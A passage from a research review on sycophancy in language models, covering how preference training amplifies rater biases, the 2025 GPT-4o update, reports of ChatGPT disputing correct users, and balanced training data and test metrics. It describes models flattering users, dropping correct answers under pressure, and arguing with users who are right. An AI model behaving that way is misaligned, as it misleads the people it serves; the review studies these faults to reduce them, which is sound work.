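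### How optimization enlarges a preference

Shapira and colleagues analyze an idealized form of training. It multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the optimization, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that all disagreeing responses to a prompt earn one reward and all agreeing responses another. Then:

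new odds of disagreeing = old odds × e^(β × (r_disagree − r_agree))

Take the rater from the first worked example, whose taste for pushback was −0.27, a mild preference for agreement. If this rater can't check a false claim, correctness has no weight, and a reward model trained on such votes would score disagreement 0.27 lower than agreement. The table shows how often a model would still correct the claim after training:

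| Strength of optimization (β) | Model that began by correcting it 50% of the time | Model that began by correcting it 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 97% |
| 5 | 21% | 93% |
| 10 | 6% | 77% |

An equally strong preference for pushback would have the reverse effect. With β at 10, a model that disputed a *correct* claim half the time would end up disputing it 94% of the time. Even weak rater preferences can therefore matter if the raters can't tell who is right and the model is also unsure.

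Real rewards vary within each group of responses, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can raise the rate of agreement even if corrections score better on average. The size of raters' preferences matters as well as their direction. Suppose the agreeing response wins 55% of votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% in the tenth. The average log-odds in favor of agreement are (9 × 0.20 − 2.94) / 10 ≈ −0.11, so the reward model would favor correction even though raters leaned toward agreement in most pairs.

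To stop the amplification, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing when the user is wrong. The penalty would be just large enough to keep training from increasing agreement with false claims. They derive its size mathematically but have not tested the penalty in training. A developer who couldn't tell when users were wrong and penalized all agreement would also train the model to dispute correct users, regardless of what its raters preferred.

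### Mixed results from Claude 2

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues looked for amplification of sycophancy using the reward model that Anthropic built to train Claude 2. They tracked three kinds: praising a text more when the user likes it, shifting toward an answer the user suggests, and repeating a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet.

In one test, an earlier Claude model wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best from samples of increasing size. As the samples grew, the chosen responses became less likely to adopt a suggested answer or repeat a mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same reward model, biased praise and repeated mistakes both became more common. The starting models and prompts also differed, so the optimization method may not explain the different results.

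When the researchers added an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers, the reward model consistently selected less sycophantic responses. The researchers also had a model write 4,096 deliberately sycophantic responses to each misconception, a few of which corrected the user anyway. For the hardest misconceptions, the response the reward model scored highest was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge that always preferred the truth. The reward model therefore scored a false response above an available truthful one in roughly half of these cases.

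Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training had probably contributed to this, but they did not measure how much.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured readiness to disagree in three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The models first learn to predict text in pretraining, then to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning, and then go through preference training. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also go through a final stage of reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check.

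The researchers used three tests. One measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user objected, and another how often it sided with the user's opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. The third was the ELEPHANT test from Cheng and colleagues, which covers emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy:

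| Test | Model | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
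| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four involved OLMo 3. The largest single increase after supervised fine-tuning was 11.7 points, in OLMo 3's tendency to side with opinions, and it came in the final stage, which used no preference pairs.

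Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly the training data evoked it. In all three model families, preferred responses evoked it more than rejected ones. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning as in preference training, and the datasets that evoked the pattern most strongly all came from the earlier stage.

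These results make it hard to infer raters' preferences from a finished model, since most of its sycophancy can predate any rating. They are much weaker evidence about human ratings themselves, because a GPT model judged the pairs for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3's labels did not come mainly from people either. A company that trains on millions of its own users' votes could see a larger effect or an opposite one.

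Human ratings may also have had an influence through the example answers. Frontier models wrote many of them, and those models had already gone through preference training at companies that don't release their data. Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence. Their tests also don't count unwarranted pushback, so a model that abandons fewer correct answers may have better judgment or may just have become more stubborn.

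### Habits that spread through neutral data

In Blank and colleagues' test, by contrast, most of OLMo 3's tendency to drop correct answers came from preference training. Its rate after supervised fine-tuning was only 38% of its rate after preference training. Blank and colleagues made a single short objection, such as "Are you sure?", while Yang and colleagues used up to four increasingly elaborate rebuttals. Under those rebuttals, OLMo 3 already gave up most of its correct answers before preference training, which left less room for an increase. On Tülu 3, both teams found that preference training reduced the tendency to drop correct answers.

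As described earlier, the rise in OLMo 3 probably came from the pairing of models that wrote the responses. Direct preference optimization, the training method used here, makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. If model C wrote every preferred response and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is:

r(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

Here p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that models C and R would write response y. The reward is high for any response that C is more likely to write than R is, so training moves the new model toward all of C's distinctive habits. These can include giving in when users object, even if the training data contains no user objections.

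Blank and colleagues tested this explanation by training 15 versions of OLMo 3, each on responses from a different pair of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the pair's sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Training on Tülu 3's original preference data slightly reduced the model's sycophancy, but training on a version rewritten by a large and a tiny model more than doubled it. OLMo 3's sycophancy rose less than half as much when it was trained only to imitate the preferred responses, so the contrast with the rejected responses mattered.

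The signal was also hard to remove. Even after the researchers discarded the 60,000 examples most closely associated with the change in behavior, the trained model was still sycophantic. A developer could read through such a dataset, find nothing wrong, and still train a model that gives in too easily.

The model trained with swapped labels almost never dropped a correct answer when challenged, although no rater had rewarded it for keeping its answers. An assistant's reluctance to back down is therefore poor evidence that raters like disagreement. All the objections in this test were mistaken, so the experiment can't show whether the model would also have resisted a valid correction.

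### Written criteria in place of raters

An LLM judge can score responses against a rubric, a written list of what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had found that human preference data favored agreement only slightly. They then tested whether innocent-sounding rubrics could make a model agree too much.

The study began with 3,602 values drawn from real conversations with AI, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. An automated search picked 20 that were especially likely to make a judge favor sycophantic responses. Claude Opus then wrote the rubrics from instructions that did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics still encouraged it. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong," and the supportiveness rubric penalized challenges to the user's position. For each value, a second rubric emphasized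 the opposite value.

The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, on each of the 40 rubrics for 1,000 steps. At each step, the model wrote a group of responses to a prompt, the judge scored them, and training reinforced those that beat the group's average:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a small bias. If four responses score 7, 7, 7 and 6, the last has an advantage of −1.73, the same as if they had scored 10, 10, 10 and 2. A rubric that takes one point off the only blunt correction in a group can thus discourage it as much as one that takes off eight.

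Models trained with rubrics that stressed a value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of tests, compared with 36.93% for models trained with rubrics that stressed its opposite and 37.89% for a model trained with a neutral judge. Inappropriate agreement was higher under the rubric that stressed the value for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The gap averaged 0.34 points at step 10, 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500, and was still growing when training stopped.

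Written criteria can therefore make a model more or less willing to challenge users even when no human judges its responses. The average effect was small, even though the researchers had chosen values likely to have an effect. When they tried 20 randomly chosen values, some rubrics increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The decrease of about one point from the neutral baseline is less certain than the gap between paired rubrics, because each rate has a margin of error of roughly 1.6 points.

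The test included no claims that the researchers had labeled valid, so a rubric that taught the model to challenge everyone would have scored well. The lower rate under the opposing rubrics could therefore partly reflect a new readiness to contradict users who are right.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented case of user ratings changing a deployed assistant. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

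The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable responses. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

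A developer can reverse a model's behavior by changing how much user feedback counts toward the reward, even if users' preferences stay the same. Suppose, hypothetically, that correcting a mistaken user scores 0.6 higher than agreeing on the main reward, while agreeing scores 0.9 higher on user feedback. If feedback gets a fifth of the total weight, correction leads by 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.30. If it gets half, agreement leads by 0.15.

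OpenAI also relied on users' responses when it decided to release the update. A trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release.

This episode counts against the idea that users reward pushback, though it isn't a controlled test. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, or break down the ratings by whether the user was right.

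### Reports that ChatGPT argues with correct users

In March 2026, after a popular Reddit post mocked ChatGPT for agreeing with everything, AI Productivity published *ChatGPT's Sycophancy Problem Persists Nearly a Year After OpenAI Promised Fixes*. Some users also had the opposite complaint that year. The same site's *ChatGPT's New Pushback Habit Looks Like an Overcorrection on Sycophancy* (2026) describes ChatGPT adding phrases such as "to push back on what you said slightly," sometimes when the user was correct. The article cites "widespread user reports" but gives no count, transcripts or test results.

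The first-hand accounts are more detailed, but they describe several different problems. In *GPT-5.3 Instant — Sycophantic Contradiction*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that the model ignores qualifications. When the user writes that something is true of "some people," the model objects that it isn't true of everyone. The user sees this as unwarranted pushback, but the model may have misread the claim as being about everyone.

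*How To Solve ChatGPT Opposition Bias?* (July 2026) reports that ChatGPT turned requests into debates in ten separate chats. A reply suggests several possible causes, including conflicting instructions, a recent change of model and the tendency of long conversations to drift off task. It also mentions another user's theory that OpenAI's efforts against sycophancy were responsible, but notes that nobody had tested this.

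The clearest example of ChatGPT disputing a fact is a viral video. In *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, an article on the news site Futurism, Landymore (2026) describes a user asking ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter *e* appears in "seventeen." It answered three, and insisted on that answer after the user correctly said four. An OpenAI employee replied that voice mode was running an older model and had not passed the question to a stronger one. This one conversation is weak evidence that ChatGPT generally challenges users, because the assistant was defending its own counting mistake.

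None of these reports measures how often ChatGPT disputes correct statements, or whether it does so more than before. The problem could be common, but people are more likely to post about irritating replies than ordinary ones. Measurements from the same period still show models giving in too easily. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models in one experiment gave up a significant share of their correct answers about climate under pressure, mostly at the first objection. The report gives no results by model for that experiment. A model could also have both faults, dropping correct answers in some conversations and disputing users' correct statements in others.

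Developers' instructions are at least as plausible a cause of a model's readiness to disagree as ratings are. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o episode quotes the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, which told them "don't be sycophantic" and to "politely push back when asked to do something that conflicts with established principles." The second instruction concerns requests more than facts, but a model could apply it too broadly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* offers some experimental support for this possibility, since its instructions against sycophancy also made models less willing to accept information from a reliable source.

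After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks. If those tests covered only cases where the user was wrong, a model could pass by disagreeing more often with everyone. It is unknown whether that happened, and AI Productivity reported that OpenAI had not commented on the behavior as of April 2026. OpenAI could check by measuring how often the model disputes correct statements after each stage of training, and whether users gave those replies a thumbs-up.

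## Preference data in which the user is sometimes right and sometimes wrong

Developers need training data in which some users are right if a model is to learn to correct mistaken users without contradicting everyone. Several teams have built such data, mostly from questions with known answers. Including both users who are right and users who are wrong has helped, but it has not always produced a model that can tell good corrections from bad ones. Most of this work takes its labels from an answer key, so methods for collecting balanced labels from people are still mostly proposals.

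### Why one kind of case is not enough

In the earlier two-weight model, with *a* for correctness and *b* for pushback, a disagreeing response has log-odds of *b* + *a* when the user is wrong and *b* − *a* when the user is right. Suppose every user in a dataset is wrong, and the disagreeing response wins 70% of the time. Then *a* + *b* ≈ 0.85, and very different raters fit the data equally well:

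| Rater | *a* | *b* | Disagreement wins, user wrong | Disagreement wins, user right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values correctness, slightly prefers agreement | 1.12 | −0.27 | 70% | 20% |
| Values only correctness | 0.85 | 0 | 70% | 30% |
| Values only pushback | 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 70% |

The raters differ only in the last column, which this dataset doesn't contain. More votes of the same kind would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not help to choose between the rows.

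A reward model trained on these votes could learn to reward either correct answers or disagreement, since both would predict the labels. Disagreement is also easier to detect, because a phrase like "that's not right" is often enough to identify it, while recognizing a correct answer takes knowledge of the subject.

The reverse problem arises if every user is right. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 80% of the time, so that *b* − *a* ≈ −1.39. A rater who cares only about correctness would produce this result, and so would one who cares only about agreement. If the user were wrong, the rater who cares about correctness would choose the disagreeing response 80% of the time, and the one who cares about agreement would choose it 20% of the time.

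If users are wrong in almost every pair, a few pairs in which the user is right make it possible to estimate separately how much weight raters give to correctness and to disagreement, but they may not change what a reward model learns. If users are wrong in 90% of pairs and raters always prefer the correct response, a reward model that always favors the response that disagrees with the user will match 90% of the labels. It would match only half if users were wrong in half the pairs.

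A model trained on one-sided data can still learn to favor correctness, and knowing a lot of facts beforehand may make this more likely. But the data fit the right and wrong rules equally well, so which one it learns depends on the model and the training method.

### Training only on users who are right

An experiment with greatest common divisors (GCDs) shows how this can go wrong. In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, on conversations in which some users asked for the GCD of two numbers and others asked the assistant to confirm an answer they proposed. The proposed answers were always correct, so every confirmation was truthful and the training data contained no sycophancy.

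The training improved the model's mathematics but also made it more likely to confirm wrong answers to GCD problems, other mathematics problems, and questions about capital cities and medical advice. The effect was largest in mathematics. The researchers counted a confirmation as sycophantic only if the model had answered correctly when asked directly, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the result.

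They then tried to prevent the problem with a small set of examples in which the assistant rejected false claims about capital cities. Mixing these into the training data was not enough, and giving them enough weight to stop the sycophancy also reduced the gains in mathematics. For GCD questions, only examples that corrected wrong GCD answers worked. A developer who balances a dataset in one subject therefore can't count on the benefit carrying over to another.

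The results varied considerably between training runs, and the method was supervised fine-tuning rather than training on preferences. But the ambiguity is the same, because every example fits both "confirm what is correct" and "confirm what the user says".

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. It used a similar dataset, in which the assistant also praised the user, and added an instruction to the training prompts telling the model that the user was correct. Most such instructions reduced the model's later agreement with wrong users on GCD problems and other tasks, plausibly because the instruction already accounted for the agreement, so training produced less of a general habit of agreeing. Instructions to *say* that the user was correct worked poorly.

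Further training can entrench sycophancy if it adds no new information about who is right. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, repeated the GCD design with larger open models. They then applied consistency training, which rewards a model for giving similar answers across different samples or versions of a prompt and often uses the model's own answers as labels. Sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs. It rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in an 8-billion-parameter base model but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned version. The researchers excluded runs in which GCD training had failed to produce sycophancy, so these figures do not show how often GCD training produces it.

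*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) took a model's answer to a plain question and trained the model to give the same answer when a user said they preferred a wrong option. This can work well when the original answers are good, but the user's preference was always wrong in this data, so a model could also have learned to avoid whatever the user liked. The study measured how often the model picked the user's suggestion and how accurate it was on questions without one. A model that avoided every suggestion would do well on both measures.

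### Building pairs from both sides

In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google fine-tuned models on synthetic claims, each paired with a randomly assigned user opinion. The opinion carried no information about whether the claim was true, so the model had to ignore it to answer correctly. In 2024, Elias Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used simulated dialogues in which persuasion sometimes improved an answer and sometimes made it worse. Models trained only to resist persuasion did badly when they should have accepted it, and models trained only to accept it had the opposite problem. Training on both gave the best overall results.

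Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used a simple design that other developers could easily copy. It starts with a question from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, together with its correct answer and a wrong one. Each question produces two preference pairs. For a question about the capital of Australia, they would look like this:

| The user believes it is | Preferred response | Rejected response |
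|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Disagrees and gives the correct answer | Agrees |
| Canberra | Agrees | Disagrees |

The user's message differs between the two rows only in the answer. The preferred response agrees with the user in one row and disagrees in the other, so a model that learned only to always agree or always disagree would get exactly half of the labels right.

Pandey also trained a control version on the same prompts and responses but swapped the preferred and rejected responses at random. This keeps the text the same but removes any consistent preference for the model to learn, so the effect of the labels can be separated from the effect of training on the text. Pandey used the control mainly to check whether training disturbed the internal signals under study.

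After training on 1,000 balanced pairs, agreement with wrong users fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. The balanced design gives good reason to expect that the models still accepted correct claims, but confirming this would require measuring agreement with correct users too, which would take little extra work.

Balancing how often the user is right does not remove differences in style. If disagreeing responses are always longer or more confident, raters' reaction to style adds the same amount to the log-odds whether the user is right or wrong. That amount cancels when we subtract the two cases to estimate how much raters value correctness, but it remains when we add them to estimate how much raters favor pushback.

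Preference researchers could borrow matching methods from two studies of models' internal activity. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) follows a true claim and a false claim with the same reply, such as "Yes, that's right." Any difference between the two cases must come from whether the reply fits the claim. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trimmed its dataset until sycophantic and non-sycophantic conversations had the same average length. To estimate *b*, though, researchers would also have to match each agreeing response with the disagreeing response that raters compare it to.

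### The cost of teaching only resistance

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, tested whether models that resist users' mistaken claims still accept correct answers from them. They collected 1,000 questions that the models had answered incorrectly. A simulated user then supplied the correct answer and added "I am not sure", and the researchers counted how often the model accepted the answer.

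They compared several methods. One was fine-tuning on the synthetic data of Wei and colleagues. Another was chain-of-thought prompting, which just asks the model to reason step by step and involves no training. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded correct final answers. The researchers' own method, SMART, searches through many possible lines of reasoning, and it also rewards individual steps that make the model more certain of the correct answer. The table gives results for two models, with accuracy measured when the user suggested something false:

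| Method | Mistral: accuracy with a misleading user | Mistral: accepts valid correction | Qwen2.5: accuracy with a misleading user | Qwen2.5: accepts valid correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 9.3% | 60.9% | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 31.4% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 42.6% | 64.8% | 50.3% | 79.6% |

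Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning made the models somewhat better at resisting false suggestions, but they then rejected most valid corrections. It is uncertain how much fine-tuning reduced acceptance of valid corrections, because the comparison lacks an acceptance rate for the original models. The nearest substitute is the rate under chain-of-thought prompting, which left the models about as easy to mislead as they were originally. Acceptance was 27 to 34 points lower with fine-tuning than with chain-of-thought prompting. Chain-of-thought prompting may itself make models more receptive, in which case the true drop was smaller.

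Beigi and colleagues conclude that training models to be skeptical of users can lead them to reject the truth. But Wei and colleagues attached users' opinions at random, so their data included users who were right. Another explanation is that a model trained to ignore opinions will ignore them even when they contain information the model lacks. A dataset with many correct users may still not train a model to accept corrections if those users only confirm answers the model would already give.

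SMART's results are encouraging because it improved resistance to mistaken users while accepting more corrections than the other trained models. Its training problems, as the researchers define them, involve users who challenge a correct answer or supply a false one. One-sided data therefore don't always produce overcorrection. However, GRPO used the same kind of reward for correct answers and accepted far fewer corrections, so rewarding correctness is not enough to prevent overcorrection.

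#### Should a model accept every correct correction?

It is debatable whether a model should accept an unsupported answer from a user who admits to being unsure. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* argues that an update is warranted if the information available at the time supports it, whether or not the new answer proves correct. On this view, a reputable source can justify an update even if it turns out to be wrong, but a lucky guess is weak evidence. A label based only on the answer key will therefore sometimes reward a model for giving in to an unsupported claim that happens to be true.

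*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this standard. When a model had answered correctly, a simulated user named a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When the model had answered incorrectly, it received a reference note with supporting evidence. A good model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

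The researchers trained four small open models with direct preference optimization. Some training data taught a model to resist unsupported pressure, some taught it to update on evidence, and a joint set taught both. These are the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. Ideally, yielding should fall and updating should rise:

| Test questions | Resistance only: yielding | Resistance only: updating | Joint: yielding | Joint: updating |
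|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (fact-checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (arithmetic) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On EX-FEVER, training for resistance alone badly damaged the model's ability to use evidence. Joint training avoided this and kept most of the resistance. On PopQA, however, resistance training slightly improved updating. Joint training did not always improve both resistance and updating, and on AQuA it made the model yield more than before.

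The other models had mixed results too. Joint training did not improve both behaviors at once on two of the four datasets for Llama 3.2, one for Gemma and three for Qwen3. Qwen3 had the least room to improve, because it gave in to pressure only 17% of the time before training.

Resistance training could also make a model distrust evidence because it came from the user. On AQuA, Llama 3.1's updating fell by 18.3 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 53.2 points when the user presented the same evidence as their own view. Developers who want users to be able to correct a model should therefore include examples in which the user supplies the evidence.

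Ma and colleagues found that many of the same components inside a model contribute to both yielding and updating, which may be why training affects them together. The pattern also appears in commercial models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When a source described as reliable made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so Opus 5 rejected correct answers as well as wrong ones.

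One gap in the joint data is that the evidence always pointed to the right answer and the bare assertions always to the wrong one. A model could do well by trusting anything that looks like a reference note. A fuller design would cross the two factors:

| | User's answer is right | User's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With evidence | Update | Examine the evidence and reject it if it is faulty |
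| Without evidence | Depends on how sure the model is | Keep the original answer |

Beigi and colleagues tested the bottom-left cell, which is the hardest to label. The model cannot always distinguish it from the cell on its right.

### Collecting balanced labels from people

Answer keys work for trivia, but developers still need people to judge tone, usefulness and claims that no key covers. Researchers also need people to find out whether raters like pushback. Five changes to the usual rating procedure might help, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

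**Reference answers.** A study could show raters the correct answer before they vote. The closest test of this is the experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which students rated a consistently wrong adviser far below an accurate one only if they had learned the right answers. Those students rated a whole series of conversations, so the result may not apply exactly to single pairs of responses. Reference answers would also help to explain a negative *b*. Raters who preferred agreement with false claims only until they saw the answer had probably shared the user's mistake, while those who still preferred it afterwards presumably liked the agreement itself.

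**Raters could judge correctness separately from preference.** Anthropic's early raters made a single choice that covered both helpfulness and honesty. Asking raters first which response is more accurate, and then which they prefer, would show whether people knowingly choose a less accurate answer. But a separate question does not make raters more accurate. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers only had to find errors, and they still missed most of those in assertive text. This change would probably work best with reference answers.

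**Expert raters** should recognize more errors, which would raise *a*. There is no obvious reason for expertise to change *b*, and an expert might enjoy a sharp correction as much as anyone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used expert labels only to check their automated grader and did not compare experts' preferences with those of ordinary raters. Experts are expensive, so developers might reserve them for claims on which ordinary raters disagree.

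Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a version of tone and length matching with people, using response pairs rewritten to differ mainly in sycophancy. The pairs concerned opinions, so the test did not vary whether the user was right. The same method would work for factual claims if researchers wrote matched agreeing and disagreeing responses to both the true and the false version of each claim.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose checking how many valid and invalid claims a dataset contains and adjusting their weights before training. They have not trained a model on reweighted data.

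Reweighting requires no new votes, but it can't correct votes for the wrong response. Among Community Alignment's American raters, 852 pairs involved valid factual claims and 375 involved invalid ones. Weighting each valid pair by about 0.72 and each invalid pair by about 1.64 would give the two groups equal influence. But these raters favored agreement by 3.4 points when the claim was valid and by 10.1 when it was invalid. Equal weighting would raise the overall margin in favor of agreement from about 5.4 to 6.8 points, because it would give more influence to the votes on invalid claims, where raters favored agreement more strongly.

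Chance may explain part of that gap, but a developer should look at how people voted on each kind of claim before giving some votes more weight. This should help where raters favor correction of false claims, as Chatbot Arena's voters slightly did when the user seemed open to criticism.

Balanced votes would also allow a more direct remedy, in which developers estimate *b* and subtract it from the reward, keeping only the part due to correctness. This resembles the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues proposed, but it would work in either direction, so it would also correct for a preference for pushback if raters had one. The correction would only be as accurate as the estimate of *b*, which could differ between subjects and groups of raters.

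### How many users should be wrong?

An even split between users who are right and users who are wrong is best for measuring raters' preferences. The rater in the first row of the first table has win rates of 70% and 20% and a *b* of −0.27. With 1,000 votes split evenly, the margin of error on *b* is about ±0.15. It grows to ±0.23 if only 10% of the users are wrong, and to ±0.31 if only 5% are, which is too large to distinguish this rater's preference for agreement from no preference.

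Training is more complicated, because a model also learns how often users are wrong. Suppose that half of the users' claims in the training data are false, but only 10% of real users' claims are. Suppose also that a claim has features three times as common among false claims as among true ones. In the training data, such a claim would be false 75% of the time. Among real users, the odds that it is false are 3 × (0.10 / 0.90), or one to three, so it would be false only 25% of the time. A model that still assumed half of all claims were false would dispute many correct users.

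Matching the real frequency avoids that error but brings back the problem in the GCD experiment. If 90% of users are right, a model that always agrees will match 90% of the labels. One compromise is to train on an even split, so that the model has to learn to tell true claims from false ones, and then adjust for the real rate. For a classifier that estimates whether a claim is false, a developer could do this by adding ln(0.10 / 0.90) ≈ −2.20 to the log-odds. Adjusting an assistant's habits is harder and would need testing on a realistic mix of users.

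The right threshold also depends on how much harm each mistake does. If failing to correct a false claim is three times as bad as disputing a true one, challenging the user is worthwhile whenever the chance that the claim is false is above 25%. The ratio might be much higher for a claim about a drug dose and much lower for one about a film's release date.

There is also no single real-world rate of user error to match. In the Community Alignment figures above, 31% of the pairs with a clearly valid or invalid factual claim had an invalid one. That probably overstates how often individual claims are wrong, because the researchers classified each message by its least valid claim. Some developers choose a mix to suit the fault they want to fix. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a study of models that process audio, used 3,750 training examples about resisting misleading feedback and 1,250 about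 the opposite kind of interaction.

The difficulty of the claims also matters. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* kept only facts that a small model could judge correctly, so that agreement with a false claim would not simply reflect ignorance. Preference researchers could likewise keep only claims that raters can judge. This would make the labels more reliable, but it would exclude the claims where raters' taste for agreement or pushback most influences their labels.

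### Claims without an agreed answer

Many claims don't fit a balanced design because they aren't clearly right or wrong. Of the pairs from Community Alignment's American raters that involved factual claims, only about 45% had claims that were clearly valid or clearly invalid. Most of the rest were contested or unverifiable. Dropping these would leave a model with little guidance on some of the conversations where it is most likely to flatter the user, while labeling them right or wrong anyway would teach it the labelers' opinions.

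The guidelines of Bhattacharjee and colleagues call for presenting different perspectives on contested claims in a balanced way. A dataset could apply this evenly by including users on both sides of such a claim. If a balanced reply beats an agreeing one when the user says remote work raises productivity, it should also win when the user says remote work lowers it.

Pairing opposite users would also make it possible to measure a taste for pushback without deciding who is right. Suppose raters compare a response arguing that remote work raises productivity with one arguing that it lowers it. Let *o* be how strongly a rater leans toward the view that it raises productivity. The log-odds that the disagreeing response wins are then:

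- user says it raises productivity: *b* − *o*
- user says it lowers productivity: *b* + *o*

The rater's opinion replaces correctness here, and its effect cancels out when the two cases are averaged. If the disagreeing response wins 30% of the time with the first user and 60% with the second, *b* ≈ −0.22, a slight preference for agreement, and *o* ≈ 0.63. This works only when raters judge replies to other people. Users who rate replies to their own messages nearly always hold the disputed opinion themselves, so we can't tell from their votes whether they dislike being contradicted or think the assistant is wrong.

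## Tests that count unwarranted disagreement as an error

Tests of finished models need to include both users who are right and users who are wrong, for the same reason that training data does. Several tests now include users who are right, or at least have a category for stubbornness, but some would still give a contrarian model an excellent score.

### How the mix of users changes the score

Suppose 80 of the 100 user claims in a test are wrong. A model that always disagrees scores 80%. A model that correctly classifies three-quarters of the true claims and three-quarters of the false ones scores 75% and ranks below it. If only half of the claims are wrong, the first model's score drops to 50% and the second's stays at 75%.

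Selectivity avoids this problem by treating the two kinds of user separately:

selectivity = share of correct corrections accepted − share of incorrect corrections accepted

A model that accepts 90% of correct corrections and 30% of incorrect ones has a selectivity of 60 percentage points. Accepting every correction scores zero, and so does rejecting every one. Adding more incorrect corrections to the test makes the estimate of the second percentage more precise but doesn't favor either of these strategies.

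Both acceptance rates are still worth reporting, because very different models can have the same selectivity. A model that accepts 90% of correct corrections and 30% of incorrect ones scores 60 points, as does a model that accepts 65% and 5%. If 80% of users' corrections are right, the first model correctly accepts or rejects 86% of them and the second 71%. If only 20% are right, the figures are 74% and 89%.

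A correction can be right only if the model's first answer was wrong, so correct and incorrect corrections concern different questions. Models tend to be less confident in their wrong answers. A model that gave in whenever its confidence was low would therefore have positive selectivity, even if it didn't evaluate what the user said.

### Right and wrong corrections in the same test

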